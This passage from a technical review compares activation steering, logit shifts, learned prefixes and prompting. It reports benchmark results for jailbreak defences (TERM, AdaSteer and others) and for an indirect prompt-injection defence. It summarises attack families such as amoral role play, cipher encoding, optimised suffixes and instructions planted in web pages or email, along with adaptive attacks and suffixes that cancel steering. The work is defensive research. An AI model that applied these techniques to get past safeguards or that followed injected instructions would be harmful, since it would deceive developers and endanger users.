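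The maths tasks are the clearest evidence of a lasting effect, because the required format comes at the end of a solution that could run to 4,096 tokens. A maths solution normally ends by stating its answer, so the vector only had to change the form of an answer the model would have written anyway. This was easier than adding the ending "Hope this helps!", which every steering vector failed to produce in Cai and colleagues' tests.

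### What a prompt changes beyond one activation

A prompt changes the activation of every token that follows it, by amounts that depend on the token and its context. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore treat prompting as activation steering with a separate strength for each token. A constant strength can't reproduce this variation, so they train a function that computes a strength from each activation, to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones.

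Cai and colleagues asked how well the best possible vector at one layer and token could compete with a prompt. They first assumed that the prompt's whole effect was equivalent to a displacement δ of the activation at that site, no longer than B and with no first-order effect on task quality. As before, let s_g be the gradient of the target score, and let P remove the directions that would change task quality. To first order, the gain from the prompt is

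s_g · δ ≤ B‖Ps_g‖

A steering vector of length B along Ps_g reaches this limit, called the prompt envelope. For larger pushes, where the score may curve, the best first-order vector falls short of the prompt by at most MB², where M is the curvature limit from the dose bound.

The proof is short because it assumes that a prompt is equivalent to one of the possible displacements at the chosen site. The best displacement must then do at least as well as the prompt, to first order. Cai and colleagues note that the assumption can fail when a prompt changes attention or cached states that the chosen site doesn't represent.

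A second result includes those changes. The prompt's tokens remain in the context, so every later layer can attend to them. Let Dₖ be the extra gain in the final target score from giving layer k the prompted context instead of the original one. The prompt's total gain is the gain from its local displacement plus the sum of the Dₖ.

In the earlier example, leaving task quality aside, each unit of x adds 0.3 to the log-odds of refusing and each unit of y adds 0.4. If a prompt moves the activation by (2, 0), it adds 0.6. The best vector of the same length, (1.2, 1.6), adds 1.0, which is more than the prompt adds at that site. But if the prompted context adds another 0.3 in each of two later layers, the prompt adds 1.2 in total, which is more than any vector of length 2 at that site can add.

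The general bound is

best steering gain ≤ prompt's gain − Σ Dₖ + K

K is an upper bound on how much a better-chosen vector could improve on the prompt's local displacement. K is small when that displacement already points in a good direction and the score curves little. If the later layers together contribute at least K, no vector of the same length at that site can beat the prompt. In the example, K is 0.53 and the later layers contribute 0.6, so no such vector can beat it.

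This may explain why written rules did so much better than steering vectors in Cai and colleagues' formatting tests, but they call it "not a validated explanation". The contributions Dₖ can be negative, so attending to the prompt many times doesn't guarantee a positive total. The bound also covers only one site and a vector no longer than the prompt's displacement. It doesn't cover steering that continues at later tokens, which their experiments used.

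### Steering as a prior and examples as evidence

Steering and prompting can have interchangeable effects on a behaviour even when they change the model's activations differently. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both as changes in how strongly a model "believes" that a concept, such as a certain personality, applies. In Bayesian terms, a steering vector changes the prior odds of the concept, and each example in the prompt adds evidence for it. The two effects add up in log-odds:

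log-odds of the concept = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and examples, respectively, affect the log-odds. The exponent 1 − α makes each new example affect the log-odds less than the one before.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes more likely than not to show the behaviour:

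N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples without steering. A steering strength of 1 lowers this number to 9, a strength of 2 lowers it to 4, and a strength of −1 raises it to 25. A small change in strength can therefore replace several examples, and near the crossover it can switch the model's usual answer.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say. The prompt included example answers that fit a person with one of five traits or outlooks, such as narcissism or moral nihilism. They varied the number of examples up to 128 and added difference-of-means vectors at different strengths. They fitted the four constants to the model's answers at some strengths and predicted its answers at others. The correlation between predicted and observed values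 averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points.

As in Chen's tests of prefixes, a fixed logit bias could not have had the same effect, because the matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half.

The formula describes the average over many prompts better than it describes single answers, and it covers only behaviours that are either present or absent. The effect of steering on log-odds was nearly linear only up to a strength of 3 for some personalities and 1.5 for others. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect. Using the formula to convert between examples and steering strength therefore requires measurements for each model and behaviour. The formula predicts how often the model gives the matching answer, but two settings with the same predicted rate may still produce text that differs in other ways.

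## Attack success rates under each method

For a steered model, "attack success" can mean three things. Most studies measure how often a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from a model steered towards safety. Others measure how often a user's text cancels the steering, so that the model drops a concept the developer wanted. The term can also cover attacks in which someone who controls the model's software uses steering to weaken its safety, which requires no clever prompt. A low rate of one kind doesn't imply a low rate of another.

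### Seven jailbreaks on three models

The comparison that Dang and colleagues published with their defence, TERM, is the broadest test of logit methods beside activation methods. It covers seven families of attack:

- AIM asks the model to play an assistant without morals.
- AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts automatically.
- Cipher hides the request in a code.
- GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to the request.
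- Jailbroken is a mix of hand-made tricks, such as role play and encodings.
- Multilingual uses languages that safety training covered poorly.
- ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as editing code.

Each cell gives the average defence success rate, then the over-refusal rate, which is averaged over XSTest and OKTest. OKTest is a set of 300 harmless questions that contain alarming words. GCG has 50 prompts and each of the other attack families has 100.

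| Defence | What it changes | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.14% / 5.60% | 41.43% / 5.00% | 30.29% / 13.73% |
| ROSE | Logits | 79.86% / 9.53% | 45.00% / 3.00% | 50.86% / 18.27% |
| Self-CD | Logits | 55.00% / 6.27% | 37.57% / 4.00% | 31.57% / 14.77% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | Activations | 76.57% / 8.57% | 69.57% / 6.83% | 41.57% / 16.67% |
| Surgical | Activations | 75.71% / 17.63% | 40.00% / 4.77% | 79.00% / 9.43% |
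| InferAligner | Activations | 71.86% / 19.53% | 65.86% / 6.60% | 70.71% / 25.57% |
| CAST | Activations | 63.43% / 5.00% | 42.00% / 4.40% | 34.14% / 18.07% |
| AdaSteer | Activations | 91.86% / 2.13% | 91.71% / 8.90% | 85.86% / 7.20% |
| TERM | Activations | 97.00% / 1.43% | 98.43% / 0.60% | 89.29% / 6.77% |

Jailbreak Antidote shifts a small share of the activation's entries along a safety direction. InferAligner takes its safety vectors from another, better-aligned model and adds them only when a check flags the input. Surgical removes a direction linked to false refusals, after taking out the part it shares with justified refusals. Surgical and Self-CD are designed mainly to reduce over-refusal, so a low defence rate doesn't mean they failed at that.

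On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 61.86% with no defence to 20.14% with ROSE, 8.14% with AdaSteer and 3.00% with TERM. On Qwen2.5, ROSE hardly helped. ROSE works only if its safe and harmful system prompts lead to different answers, and a jailbreak may make the model comply under both. This could explain why ROSE blocked none of the ReNeLLM attacks on Qwen2.5, while the undefended model blocked 3%. On Llama, ROSE raised the share of ReNeLLM attacks blocked from 37% to 85%.

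The averages also hide large differences between attacks. CAST blocked every AIM and AutoDAN attack on Llama but none of the Cipher attacks.

### Reused results and a change of scoring

Most of this table appeared a year before TERM, in *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The defence rates for the undefended models and the seven older methods match in all but one cell. For the undefended Llama on Multilingual attacks, *AdaSteer* gives 67% and TERM gives 22%. Only 22% fits the average of 38.14% that both papers give, so 67% is probably a misprint. Apart from rounding and small slips, the older methods' over-refusal rates also equal 100% minus the compliance rates in *AdaSteer*. The two papers therefore don't confirm each other's results for ROSE, Self-CD or CAST.

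The scoring may also differ between the papers. For AdaSteer, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer explicitly rejected the user's question. For TERM, Dang and colleagues asked it whether the answer blocked the harmful aim. A model that garbles a coded request neither refuses nor helps, so it would fail under the AdaSteer criterion but pass under the TERM one.

The Cipher results suggest that this happened. All three undefended models in the table above have a defence rate of 0% on Cipher, but Dang and colleagues found rates of 91% to 99% in a separate test of nine other undefended models. They also tested two weakened versions of TERM on Llama 3.1 that blocked at most 5% of AIM and Multilingual attacks, and both scored 99% on Cipher. The undefended Llama would probably score about as high under the same judge.

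Leaving out Cipher changes the gap between the two best methods:

| Average over the other six attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer | 93.5% | 92.3% | 87.7% |
| TERM | 96.7% | 98.7% | 87.5% |

TERM's lead disappears on Gemma and shrinks on Llama. It remains large on Qwen2.5, but the more generous standard could have raised TERM's scores on other attacks too. The over-refusal rates also use different standards. Zhao and colleagues counted only full compliance as a success, so the older methods' rates include partial refusals, while TERM's rate includes only responses without a substantive answer.

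### How AdaSteer sets its strength

AdaSteer adds a refusal vector whose strength depends on the prompt. The vector d is a difference of means between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. For a new prompt with activation h, AdaSteer measures its position along this direction, starting from the average μ of the harmful prompts that the model answered:

p = (h − μ) · d

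Zhao and colleagues found that the steering strength needed rises almost linearly with a prompt's distance from refusal. They therefore set the strength as λ = wp + b, where p is the prompt's position relative to refusal. To fit w and b, they took harmful prompts that the model had answered and recorded how much steering it took to turn each answer into a refusal.

Harmless prompts can also lie far from refusal, and this rule alone would push them hard. AdaSteer therefore takes a second measurement, along the difference of means e between harmless and harmful prompts that the model answered. The further a prompt lies on the harmless side, the more AdaSteer adds of a second vector, which pushes towards compliance. The paper defines that vector as d(d·e), which is parallel to d. With λ′ for the second strength, the whole intervention at a layer is

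h′ = h + [λ + λ′(d·e)] d

AdaSteer thus moves each activation along a single line, and the two measurements determine how far and in which direction. On Llama, the average λ′ ranged from 0.22 to 0.32 across the three sets of harmless prompts and from −0.11 to 0.10 across the seven attacks.

Without the refusal push, AdaSteer blocked 39.57% of attacks on Llama, about the same as with no defence. Without the compliance push, it still blocked 91.57%, but the share of harmless requests it fully answered fell from 97.80% to 74.35%, so the compliance push mainly prevents needless refusals.

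The directions need little data. Zhao and colleagues used 15 harmful prompts that Llama had answered, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for Gemma, plus equal numbers of refused prompts and of harmless prompts. They then adjusted the fitted lines on a validation set that included four other well-known jailbreak prompts. AdaSteer had therefore been tuned against jailbreaks before the final test, although none of these four was in it.

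### How TERM decides when to act

TERM has no refusal vector. At each step, it takes the spread of attention in one layer, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (equal on all tokens), and subtracts the same measure for the end of the prompt and a small margin. Call the result dₜ. With the settings for Llama 3.1, and apart from a small floor under vₜ, the program then computes

vₜ = 0.92vₜ₋₁ + 0.08dₜ²

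ηₜ = σ(20(dₜ/√vₜ − 0.3))

Cₜ = 0.5Cₜ₋₁ + 0.5ηₜ

ωₜ = 1 − 9Cₜ, limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by √vₜ puts the deviations of different prompts on a common scale, and Cₜ carries the signal from one token to the next. The program multiplies layer 12's contribution to the residual stream by ωₜ at the last eight positions. An ωₜ of 1 leaves the contribution unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses its sign.

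These settings make TERM work much like a switch. At the first token v₁ is 0.08d₁², so d₁/√v₁ is +3.5 or −3.5, whatever the size of the deviation. If attention is more spread out than at the end of the prompt, η₁ is almost exactly 1, C₁ is 0.5, and ω₁ reaches its limit of −1. If attention is more concentrated, η₁ is almost 0 and the layer works normally.

The reason this stops jailbreaks is less clear. Dang and colleagues found that the reversal moved activations towards a refusal direction on GCG attacks and away from it on harmless XSTest prompts. They also tested Cₜ as an alarm that went off at high values but didn't change the models' output. With the threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms in the calibration data, it caught almost none of the attack prompts. A version that took the signal's direction into account caught 65% of them by the fourth step. The alarm test used a different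 layer on Llama, so it doesn't contradict the defence results, but it does suggest that a high Cₜ isn't simply a sign of a harmful request.

The average gain also includes losses. Of the attack prompts tested on Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.85% that had succeeded against the plain model, but let through 8.62% that the plain model had blocked. Over-refusal rose from 2.87% to 7.40%. Across the nine additional models, the defence rate rose by between 0.6 points (Llama 3.2 3B, which already blocked 95%) and 42 points (Qwen3-1.7B).

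### Site or adaptation?

Activation methods did not consistently outperform logit methods. ROSE, a logit method, beat four of the six activation methods on Llama and two of them on each of the other models. On Qwen2.5, attack success rates under the activation methods ranged from 40% to 98%.

Whether a method adapts to the input fits the ranking better, since AdaSteer and TERM, which both adapt, came first and second on Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma. But adapting helps only if the method's measurement of the input identifies attacks. CAST and InferAligner also check the input before they act, yet CAST was among the weakest methods on Qwen2.5 and Gemma. According to Zhao and colleagues, CAST's condition distinguishes plainly harmful requests from harmless ones but misses jailbreaks because they imitate harmless requests.

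Adaptation helps TERM and AdaSteer mainly by letting them steer strongly against attacks without also refusing harmless requests. When TERM was tested without its comparison to the prompt's own baseline, it still blocked 93.71% of attacks on Llama, but it also refused 77.83% of harmless requests.

The layer at which the intervention is applied can also matter. Dang and colleagues moved it from layer 12 to layer 32, the last layer, while still measuring at layer 12. The defence rate on GCG and Jailbroken attacks stayed at 99%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 98.8%. A change at the last layer acts almost directly on the logits, but this result is limited evidence against late interventions because the test reversed a whole layer's contribution with settings chosen for layer 12. A well-designed logit shift would be much more selective.

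Neither paper includes a fair test, which would use the same measurement to set the strength of both a logit method and an activation method. ROSE uses the same α for every prompt, so the gap between it and AdaSteer reflects both where each method intervenes and whether it adapts its strength to the prompt. The winning method in each paper is also the one its authors developed and tuned.

On six shared attacks against Gemma, AlphaSteer, another activation defence, blocked 99.33% and TERM blocked 89.17%. But AlphaSteer also refused 20.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 5.2% for TERM, so their ranking depends on the weight given to over-refusal.

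A method's label can also obscure where it intervenes. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) calls one of its defences "logit-based", although the defence changes activations. It uses logits to choose layers and tokens, builds a vector from those tokens' unembedding weights, and adds the vector to hidden layers.

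All of these figures come from fixed sets of attack prompts that nobody rewrote to defeat a particular defence. Dang and colleagues leave attacks adapted to TERM and multi-turn attacks to future work.

### Defences in the input embeddings

Instead of adding a learned prefix, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, change the embeddings of the user's own words, and do so separately for each prompt. Their method, TSA, generates an answer and sends it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. The highest score is Φ(X), where X is the matrix of prompt embeddings. TSA then adds small random changes Uᵢ to the embeddings and generates new answers to see how the score responds:

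g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Here μ is the size of the random changes and N is their number. The estimate g adds the changes that raise the score and subtracts those that lower it, so it approximates the direction in which harm increases. TSA steps in the opposite direction and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.1 or ten rounds have passed. It needs no gradients from the model. The steps were so small that the nearest word to each changed embedding was always the original word.

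The table compares TSA with three other defences on Llama 3.1 8B by the number of prompts whose answers the moderation service flagged as harmful. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and, if most of the answers are safe, returns one of them. RESTA also uses several copies, but adds random noise to their embeddings.

| Defence | WildJailbreak: 2,000 disguised harmful requests | HarmBench: 400 direct harmful requests |
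|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | 122 | 13 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 22 |
| RESTA | 199 | 25 |
| TSA | 0 | 0 |

In this outside test, AdaSteer reduced flagged answers by 61% on WildJailbreak but didn't help on direct requests. The rise from 17 to 22 on HarmBench is small enough to be chance. These rates aren't comparable with the defence rates above because the moderation service scores the content of an answer, not whether the model refused, so a refusal that repeats the harmful request can get a high score.

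TSA's result of zero flagged answers also needs caution, because the same service guides the search and grades the outcome, and the search continues until the score is low. The result shows that the search nearly always succeeds on this model, but another judge might still find some of the answers harmful. On the small Gemma 3 1B, the search often failed, and 59 of the 278 flagged answers on WildJailbreak were still flagged afterwards. On Llama, each optimised prompt took about 11 to 13 seconds.

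A developer trains a learned prefix once and applies it to every prompt, so TSA can't substitute for one. Directed representation optimization (DRO) is closer because it trains a fixed soft prompt to move the model's internal representations towards refusal. Saglam and Kalogerias describe DRO but don't test it, and the TERM and AdaSteer comparisons contain no learned prefix either. None of these studies tests a learned prefix, an activation change and a logit shift under one protocol, so their results don't establish how the three methods rank by attack success.

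### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Some attackers never write to the model directly. In an indirect prompt injection, they put instructions in a web page or email and wait for an AI agent to read it. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, defends against this with a steering vector built from pairs of cases that differ in whether the model follows the hidden instruction. During prefill, the program subtracts the vector from every token that came from a tool, such as a web search or an email reader, and rescales the result to its original length:

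h′ = ‖h‖ (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α is the steering strength. The program treats all retrieved text the same way and leaves the user's own request alone. It doesn't try to detect attacks, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

The main test used 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with software tools. The compromise rate is the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded. Useful work is the number of tasks a model completed when there was no attack, as a percentage of the number the undefended model completed.

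| Model | Compromise rate: undefended | Compromise rate: steered | Useful work kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

CounterSteer also did well against other defences on gpt-oss-20b, with a compromise rate of 9.1% and 90.6% of useful work kept. Spotlighting, a written-prompt defence that marks retrieved text as untrusted, had a compromise rate of 42.0%. AGRI, which inserts a safety reminder into the model's reasoning when a probe detects an attack, had a lower compromise rate than CounterSteer, at 6.2%, but kept only 78.0% of useful work. The comparison included no logit method or learned prefix.

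Unlike the jailbreak comparisons, this study also tested an adaptive attack, in which a program called AutoDojo rewrote each injection up to six times based on the defended agent's responses. The defence reduced this attack's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the remaining successes on gpt-oss-20b came from the original wordings, which succeeded 14.7% of the time. When Russinovich gave an attacker the exact vector and let it use gradients to optimise an attack, 2 of 52 attempts succeeded.

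How well the defence works depends heavily on the attacker's aim. A search over many wordings made the agent call the wrong tool in 3 of 18 test cases. It changed a detail in a legitimate call, such as the account number in a payment, in 13 of 18, compared with 18 of 18 without the defence. Single attempts to change a detail succeeded 30.3% of the time, down from 70.8%. Against SecAlign, a defence that retrains the model's weights, the same search succeeded in 1 of 18 cases.

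Russinovich traced this weakness to where the model's decision to follow the instruction appears. In the wrong-tool attacks, it appears in the activations for the retrieved text, where the vector acts. In the attacks that changed details, probes could detect the decision only while the model was writing the value, and steering at that stage didn't remove the weakness either.

### User text that cancels a steer

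The attacks so far try to obtain something harmful, but Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tested whether a user can simply undo the steering. They steered models towards 50 AxBench concepts, such as connections in electrical circuits, while the models answered unrelated requests. An attacker then added a suffix to the requests to remove the concept from the replies while keeping them fluent. The attack counted as a failure if the concept remained or the reply became useless.

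Mancelle-3B's developers compared their model with written prompts, steering vectors and LoRA. The model has a separate control channel from the start of its training. The part that generates text can read this channel but can't change it, so a user's words can't overwrite the control signal. The developers didn't test a logit method.

The simplest attack used a language model to propose up to eight suffixes for each concept and kept only those that lowered the concept score. Written prompts retained 26% of their concept score on Qwen2.5-3B and 19% on SmolLM3-3B. Mancelle retained 92% with control signals built from examples and 88% with signals built from a one-sentence description.

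A stronger attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote 64-token suffixes and received no reward when the reply's fluency fell below a set minimum. It removed up to 95% of the steered concepts from the ordinary models. On Mancelle, it removed 2 of 37 concepts when the signals came from examples and 1 of 33 when they came from descriptions.

Training accounts for part of this difference. When Castillo and colleagues trained an ordinary model, Pythia-2.8B, to follow steering instructions in its prompt, the model kept 85% of its concept score against the eight proposed suffixes, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still removed 21 of the model's 47 steered concepts.

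The strongest attack added a learned suffix of four trained vectors, rather than words, after the request. It requires access to the model's embeddings and gradients. Written prompts and LoRA kept about half of their effect or less. Steering vectors kept a larger share, but their effect was smaller to begin with. On SmolLM3 before the attack, the difference-of-means vector scored about 0.6 out of 2 for the concept at the strength chosen for the attack, while a written prompt scored 1.2 and no steering about 0.3. After the attack, no ordinary method scored above 0.60, while Mancelle scored 1.06 with signals from examples and 0.97 with signals from descriptions.

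The results show that a user can cancel steering that works on ordinary requests by adding a few well-chosen words, with no loss of fluency to reveal the change. Developers who steer for safety can't convert these shares into rates of harmful answers, because the concepts tested were harmless and the models were small.

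## Fluency and retained ability under steering

A steered model can resist every attack in a test and still write badly, ignore part of a request or get ordinary questions wrong. Over-refusal is easier to measure than damaged text or lost ability, and the usual measures of those two can disagree.

### How each method damages text

A steering vector degrades output mainly by pushing activations outside their normal range. For example, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025, *In-Distribution Steering*) used MERA, which pushes harder the further an activation falls below a threshold, to stop Gemma-2-2B refusing a request about misusing prescription drugs. The answer began with "Here are some common" and then broke into fragments such as "amphe" and "for the". MERA's average strength on that set of prompts was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for a method that kept the text readable. A strength that works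 for a single-token answer can be too high for a whole response, because each disturbed token becomes context for the next.

A fixed logit bias doesn't change the current activations, but it stays the same however often a favoured word has already appeared. If a word normally has a 1% chance at each position, a bias of 1.5 raises that to 4.3%, so a 200-token answer contains the word about nine times instead of twice. A bias of 5 raises the chance to 60%. The repetition may be worse in real text, because each occurrence can make the next one more likely. SWAI's candidate filter wouldn't prevent this, because it still favours the word wherever it fits.

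A learned prefix can override the task by taking attention away from the request. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, and that loss does not penalize the prefix for overriding other requests. In an extreme case, Chen's prefixes pushed Qwen3.6 towards one answer almost regardless of the syllogism.

### What perplexity misses

Repetition can greatly lower perplexity. Suppose the scoring model gives each token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. The text then repeats the sentence nine times, and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9 because the sentence is already in the context. The perplexity of the whole text drops to 1.4, although readers would prefer the single sentence.

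Steering that barely works also scores well on perplexity, because text that hardly changes stays as predictable as before. When Vogels and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-7B towards preferring short-term rewards, plain addition at strength 1.5 had the lowest perplexity of the four methods, 2.81, but made the behaviour a third less common than without steering. Their method had a perplexity of 3.14 and produced the behaviour in 68% of the cases where it had been missing. High perplexity is more informative. In the refusal test where MERA's text became incoherent, its perplexity was 18.1, against 7.9 for the method of Vogels and colleagues.

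"Perplexity" can also refer to different measurements. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) measures it on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, which shows whether steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose but doesn't evaluate the model's own output. SWAI lowered perplexity on one rewriting task and raised it on another, and neither result alone shows whether the writing was good.

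A judge model can catch repetition and broken grammar in the output but miss a loss of knowledge. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one way of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty still scored 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the unsteered model under an honest prompt. The same setting cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 82.2% to 65.8%. A fair test therefore needs to measure judged fluency and task accuracy as well as perplexity.

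### AxBench: concept, instruction and fluency

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared written prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They used each method to try to get the model to include an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, picked the best strength using five of the instructions and scored the answers to the other five.

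The judge's grades for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f) are each 0, 1 or 2, and their harmonic mean is

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any grade is zero. A fluent response that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction has grades of 2, 0 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.33, but the combined score is 0.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of all sites tested |
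|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
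| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

LoReFT trains small edits to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so a single direction can steer much better than one found by the standard method. Training a direction doesn't guarantee a good score, since the supervised steering vector, trained only to make example responses more likely, came last. Prompting gained most from the larger model, probably because that model follows instructions better.

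Increasing the steering strength lowered the instruction score for every method. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose at first and then fell, so when steering was strong enough, the output neither followed the instruction nor expressed the concept.

AxBench also confirms that detecting a concept is much easier than producing it. The linear probe ranked a text containing a concept above one without it about 94% of the time, and no method did better, but the probe was almost useless for steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected each concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

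PCA and LAT did much worse in AxBench than in Cai and colleagues' formatting tests, where both methods matched the difference of means. The example texts probably explain this, because AxBench applied PCA only to texts that contained the concept and paired texts at random for LAT. Both methods could easily have picked up the texts' subject matter instead of the concept.

Later work, such as the trained vectors that act on only four prompt tokens, has narrowed the gap with prompting but has not reliably closed it. Six months after AxBench, Wu (2025) concluded in *On representation steering* that methods acting on activations still trailed prompting. Wu saw a stronger case for using them to suppress concepts, where a user's text can override a written prompt.

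Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it used poor feature labels. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a catalogue in which language models describe what each feature seems to represent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. On several of the 11 forums tested, the matched features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Overall, they still steered it less well than prompting did.

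Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Their results show that some features steer well, but a developer can't assume that a good one exists for any given concept. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, so part of the improvement may come from simpler concepts. They found responses that clearly matched the concept but received a concept grade of 0, which is a reason to distrust small differences between AxBench scores. They call steering with features "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than for products.

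### RealControlBench: three models and five domains

Cai and colleagues built RealControlBench, published in October 2026, around tasks where success usually has a definite test. Its five domains are:

- following a formatting rule that appears nowhere in the prompt
- using software tools, or asking for details or declining when a call isn't possible
- solving maths problems
- shortening the reasoning without losing the right answer
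- judging whether an agent's proposed command is safe

Each cell below gives the success rate, in percent, with no steering, with a written prompt and with the best internal method. The internal methods are the five from the formatting tests, plus sparse autoencoder features on Gemma.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
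| Tools: first decision | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| Tools: follow-up | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tools: whole conversation | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Maths: MATH500 | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Maths: AMC 2023 | 60.0 / 57.5 / 60.0 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 35.0 | 12.5 / 7.5 / 15.0 |
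| Maths: AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 20.0 / 26.7 | 6.7 / 6.7 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Safety judgements | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

The formatting averages combine very different results for individual rules. Adding a single direction to the residual stream produced all-lowercase answers 79% to 90% of the time. The best rate for one-sentence answers was 71% on Qwen and 13% on Gemma, while the best rate for avoiding commas was 31% on Qwen and 64% on Gemma. At most 15.5% of steered answers ended with a question, and unsteered Qwen already ended 16% of its answers that way. Written prompts reached at least 86% on every rule and model, even on the fixed closing sentence, where every internal method scored 0%. Lowercase worked best at the latest of the three layers tested and one-sentence answers at the middle one, so a developer would have to tune the layer separately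 for each rule.

Steering succeeded more often than prompting in whole conversations with tools. On Qwen, it succeeded in 63 of 600 conversations (10.50%), compared with 57 (9.50%) for prompting. Steering had 42 successes to prompting's 28 on Llama, and 7 to 6 on Gemma. The steering results are the best of several methods, which slightly favours steering when the results are this close. Even on Qwen, where its success rate was highest, steering failed in about nine conversations out of ten.

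On follow-up turns, prompting clearly outperformed steering on all three models. The setup suggests this was because the same vector stayed active after the user had supplied a missing detail, so a model steered towards asking for details was still pushed to ask when it should have called the tool. A written instruction also stays in the context, but the model can stop following it once it no longer applies.

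Steering produced the best MATH500 scores on Qwen and Gemma, up to 2.9 percentage points above the unsteered models, while prompting lowered both models' scores. Steering didn't reliably improve scores on the other competitions. With LAT, Llama solved 14 of the 40 AMC problems instead of 10, but only one of the 30 AIME problems instead of two. Qwen's AIME score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, a difference of five problems.

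Prompts were better at shortening the reasoning. Asking for brevity cut its length by 30% to 42% and lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.6 points. On Qwen and Gemma, no internal method cut the length by more than 3.2%. On Llama, the linear probe's vector cut it by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%.

The safety scores are less impressive than steering's two wins suggest. Most of the test commands were safe, so labelling every command safe would have been correct for 65% of Qwen's set, 75% of Llama's and 86% of Gemma's. Doing so would miss every dangerous command, but the comparison shows that the steered models still wrongly flagged many harmless ones.

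RealControlBench doesn't test logit shifts or learned prefixes, so its results apply only to activation steering and written prompts. AxBench's main comparison also leaves out logit shifts and learned prefixes.

### Steering only below a threshold

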